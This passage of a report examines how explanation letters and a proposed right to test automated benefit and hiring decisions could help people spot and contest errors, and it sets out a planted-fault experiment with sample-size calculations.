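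Her tests are not equally convincing. Changing the graduation year gives strong evidence because the year mostly reveals her age. Changing the name alters both her apparent sex and her apparent ethnicity, so she can't tell which one affected the result. The employer also has a good objection to the test that changes the technologies, since someone who knows the old ones may not know the new ones. Stewart accepts that people will argue about which changes are harmless and leaves that to whoever decides the appeal.

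Freiesleben and colleagues, and Huang and Grote, also want people to be able to run a limited number of tests, though for somewhat different reasons. None of the three proposals has been put into practice.

### Objections to the right to test

The most obvious objection is that people would use the tests to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 tests would cover less than 1 per cent of the possible inputs to a typical system. He adds that civil-rights groups have tested American landlords with matched pairs of applicants since 1968, and that the cheating critics predicted never happened.

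However, a cheat may need only one number. Suppose a tenant is hiding a second wage and wants to know the highest monthly income she could have without the system flagging her. If there are 100 possible answers, she can find the right one in seven tests by trying the middle one, discarding half the range and repeating. Stewart makes an exception for fraud detection, where a licensed representative would run the tests on the claimant's behalf, possibly after a delay. Linda Marsh would therefore need a representative under his scheme.

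Organisations could cheat too, by making a system behave well only during tests. Stewart compares this to fraud in vehicle emissions tests. He suggests surprise inspections in which regulators try changes the organisation doesn't expect.

Companies may object that the tests would expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that some information could leak, but reply that the right to contest a decision may mean little without this kind of access, and that an organisation that can't support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. The judge in Houston took a similar view of the teachers' scores.

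Comparing a claimant with other people raises more privacy problems than letting her test changes to her own details. Such tests tell her little about anyone else, but Freiesleben and colleagues warn that showing her real people with similar details could reveal private information. A council can largely avoid this by giving totals for large groups instead.

On cost, Stewart notes that Americans dispute about 8 million credit-report entries a year, at $5 to $10 each. That is equivalent to 4 per cent of the 200 million people with active credit, and he expects similar demand for testing. He probably underestimates demand, because most of those 200 million people have no refusal to dispute, while people who have just lost a job or a benefit have much more reason to ask for a test. Organisations would also have to keep old versions of their models working, though standard software can help.

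Many people would struggle to think of useful tests. Stewart proposes a standard set of 10 to 15 that would run automatically and cover race, sex, age and disability. The proposal also includes a plain-language report and publicly funded helpers for harder cases. The standard set would miss Linda Marsh's problem. She could suggest the right test herself, but only if the council had told her which October payments it counted.

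An organisation could also run the tests, send a report and change nothing. Stewart admits this, but thinks tests are harder to fake than a written disclosure because a regulator can repeat them. That is a fair point if a regulator does repeat them. A claimant also needs somebody who can act on the result, so the document that offers her a test should name that person and set a deadline.

### A page for Linda Marsh

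Here is a fuller version of the second invented letter to Linda Marsh, with figures from the earlier examples.

> Your housing benefit
>
> We have ended your benefit because we could not confirm your income.
>
> You told us that you earn £900 every four weeks. Our records show £1,800 for October: £900 on 2 October and £900 on 30 October.
>
> A computer system gave your claim a score of 82 out of 100 for possible fraud. A caseworker checks every claim that scores above 70.
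>
> In a test on past claims, the system flagged 5,000 people. After any appeals, 4,000 of them had done nothing wrong.
>
> Of those 5,000 people, 600 had two four-weekly paydays in one month, and 588 of those 600 had done nothing wrong.
>
> Our fraud policy says we will look at your payslips before we end your benefit, and we will never end it because of a score alone.
>
> If anything here is wrong or incomplete, call Priya Shah on the number below by 9 December. She did not work on your claim, and she can restore your benefit. Payslips or bank statements are enough proof of income. You or an adviser can ask her to run the score again with different figures. She will give you her decision by 23 December and correct any mistake in your record.

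Each part of the page has a reason to be there.

| Part of the page | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| The October payments | In the maze experiments, people caught more mistakes when an explanation was easy to check |
| The score and threshold | The CJEU requires organisations to explain the procedure they actually applied to a person's data |
| How many flagged people had done nothing wrong | A system can be 95 per cent accurate while most of its flags are false alarms |
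| Other people with two paydays | The case against iTutorGroup depended on comparing many applicants |
| The fraud policy | The Midas Project found OpenAI's missing risk tiers by comparing its promises with its reports |
| A new run of the score | Stewart's right to test, with an official running the system |
| What counts as proof | The judge in Idaho ordered the state to define a standard that nobody had written down |
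| A named person | The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed generally preferred a human reviewer |

The page gives whole numbers, such as 4,000 of 5,000, because people who are less confident with numbers find these easier to understand than percentages, according to research cited by Bogucka and colleagues.

The line about paydays would help Linda Marsh most, but it is also the one the council is least likely to print, because any official who saw the figure ought to fix the system before sending the letter. Deciding which groups to count is also hard. The council could start with the main reason for each flag and report how often people flagged for that reason had done nothing wrong.

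The page leaves out the system's overall accuracy and the weight of each input, since neither would help her much. It also has no general warning that AI can make mistakes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI-generated information, found that some people took such warnings as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more.

The page could still encourage unfounded objections. A tenant who was hiding income might read that most flagged people had done nothing wrong and decide to try objecting. If many did, Priya Shah would have less time for Linda Marsh.

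### What the closest studies leave out

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer than the card experiment to measuring whether lay people can find a fault. They made up 10,000 job candidates and built biases by age, gender and language fluency into the data. Then they gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job-seekers a dashboard that showed how fairly a job-matching system treated different groups. Participants picked a characteristic and named the group they thought the system treated worst.

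Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 named the wrong one, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of women or men. People who spent longer on the tasks did better, but people who understood the fairness measures did no better than those who didn't. This is encouraging because it suggests that a clear display can reveal a fault to someone who doesn't follow the statistics behind it.

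The study also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on asking readers whether they understood a document. Participants' confidence in their understanding correlated at only 0.26 with their test scores, but at 0.51 with their previous familiarity with fairness measures, so people apparently felt they understood what looked familiar.

However, every participant saw a biased system and was told to find the group it treated worst. Some may have guessed correctly from what they already knew about discrimination in hiring. Because Verheyden and colleagues had no unbiased system for comparison, they couldn't measure how often people would see a bias that wasn't there.

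False alarms matter because a document can make people suspicious of everything. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no note about AI, a one-line note or a detailed one. Only the detailed note lowered trust, but both notes made people check sources more often. The experiment didn't compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones, so it can't show whether readers became better at spotting inaccurate articles or just warier of all of them.

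Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to faults. Bogucka and colleagues describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one.

### A planted-fault test

The test described here is this report's own proposal for measuring whether a document supports challenge.

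Researchers would build two versions of the council's fraud system. The sound version spreads four-weekly wages over the year, and the faulty version adds up all the wages paid in a calendar month. Each reader plays a claimant who has lost her benefit, and gets a small file of payslips and bank statements. With the faulty version, the file shows one job with two paydays in October, so the decision is wrong. With the sound version, it shows a second job she never declared, so the decision is right.

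Each reader also gets one of the documents being compared, such as the page above or a short letter with a single reason. The researchers assign the systems and documents at random and don't tell readers that the system might be faulty.

Readers then choose whether to object. Objecting should take some effort, because it does in real life. Readers might have to fill in a form and give up a small part of their payment, which they would get back with a bonus if they were right. The form should ask for their reason, so that researchers can distinguish readers who found the fault from those who only sensed that something was wrong.

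A document's score is the percentage of readers who object to the faulty system minus the percentage who object to the sound one. These results are invented:

| Document | Object to the faulty system | Object to the sound system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| C | 15% | 15% | 0 |

Document A supports challenge. Document B mostly makes people suspicious, but a researcher who tested only the faulty system would have ranked it best. Document C doesn't help people tell the systems apart. To find out whether it also reassures them, the researchers would need another group that was told the decision but given no document. If 30 per cent of that group objected to each system, document C would have halved objections, including the justified ones.

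Suppose a council ends 1,000 claims and 100 of those decisions are wrong. With document A, it would receive 60 justified objections and 180 unfounded ones, so a quarter of all objections would be justified. With document B, it would receive 70 justified objections and 585 unfounded ones, so only about one in nine would be justified. That is barely more than the one in ten decisions that were wrong overall, so an objection would give an official almost no evidence that the decision was wrong.

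The score counts a missed mistake and an unfounded objection as equally bad, but many people would disagree. Document B helps ten more wronged claimants than document A, but it also leads to 405 more unfounded objections. A tenants' group might think that worthwhile if those ten people would otherwise lose their homes. Researchers should therefore publish both percentages as well as the score.

### How many readers the test needs

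Suppose researchers want to compare two documents and care about a difference of at least 20 points between their scores. They need four groups of readers, one for each combination of document and system. The number of readers in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *S* ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect, 0.20. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size if there is one. *S* measures how much the results are likely to vary by chance. To calculate it, they multiply the share of readers they expect to object in each group by the share they expect not to, then add the four results.

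If they expect 60 per cent of readers given one document to object to the faulty system and 35 per cent to object to the sound one, that document's score is 25. If they expect 50 and 45 per cent with the other document, its score is 5. *S* is then 0.24 + 0.2275 + 0.25 + 0.2475, or 0.965, and the test needs about 190 readers in each of the four groups, or 760 altogether.

Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about four times as many readers. A difference as large as the one between documents A and B in the table would take only 54 readers in each group.

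Testing the sound system as well as the faulty one takes four times as many readers. If researchers tested only the faulty one, they could detect a 20-point difference in objections with about 190 readers in total, but they couldn't tell document A from document B.

A study the size of the card experiment, which had 105 ordinary people, would be too small. With four groups of about 26, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than 50 points. But an online study could easily recruit 760 people to read one page each. The apartment-price experiments had five times as many participants.

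### From the experiment to real decisions

A page could do well in this test because its author knew about the payday fault. To prevent this, researchers should plant several faults, such as a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name or a payslip that the council never recorded. Somebody other than the page's author should choose the faults after the documents are finished. At least one fault should concern something the page doesn't mention, to show whether readers wrongly take the omission as proof that nothing is wrong.

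Volunteers also have less to lose than Linda Marsh and less to discourage them from objecting, so the test can show which of two documents is better, but probably not how many real claimants would object.

A council could find that out with real letters. It shouldn't plant mistakes in anyone's benefits, but its ordinary decisions already contain some. It could send the new page to a random half of the people whose benefits it ends and its usual letter to the rest. Independent reviewers who didn't know who had objected would then re-examine every decision, and the council would restore the benefits it had wrongly stopped. If one decision in ten was wrong and people objected as often as in the sample-size example, the council would need to send about 1,100 of each letter to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. Re-examining 2,200 decisions would be expensive, but the council would also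 learn how often it was wrong.

Researchers could adapt the experiment to the release of a model. They might give legislators' assistants a company's safety framework and system card, omit from half of the cards a risk tier the company had promised to report, and ask the assistants whether they would object to the release. This could test whether the assistants catch broken promises, because the researchers would know which cards break one, but not whether they can spot bad judgments about risk that nobody can check.
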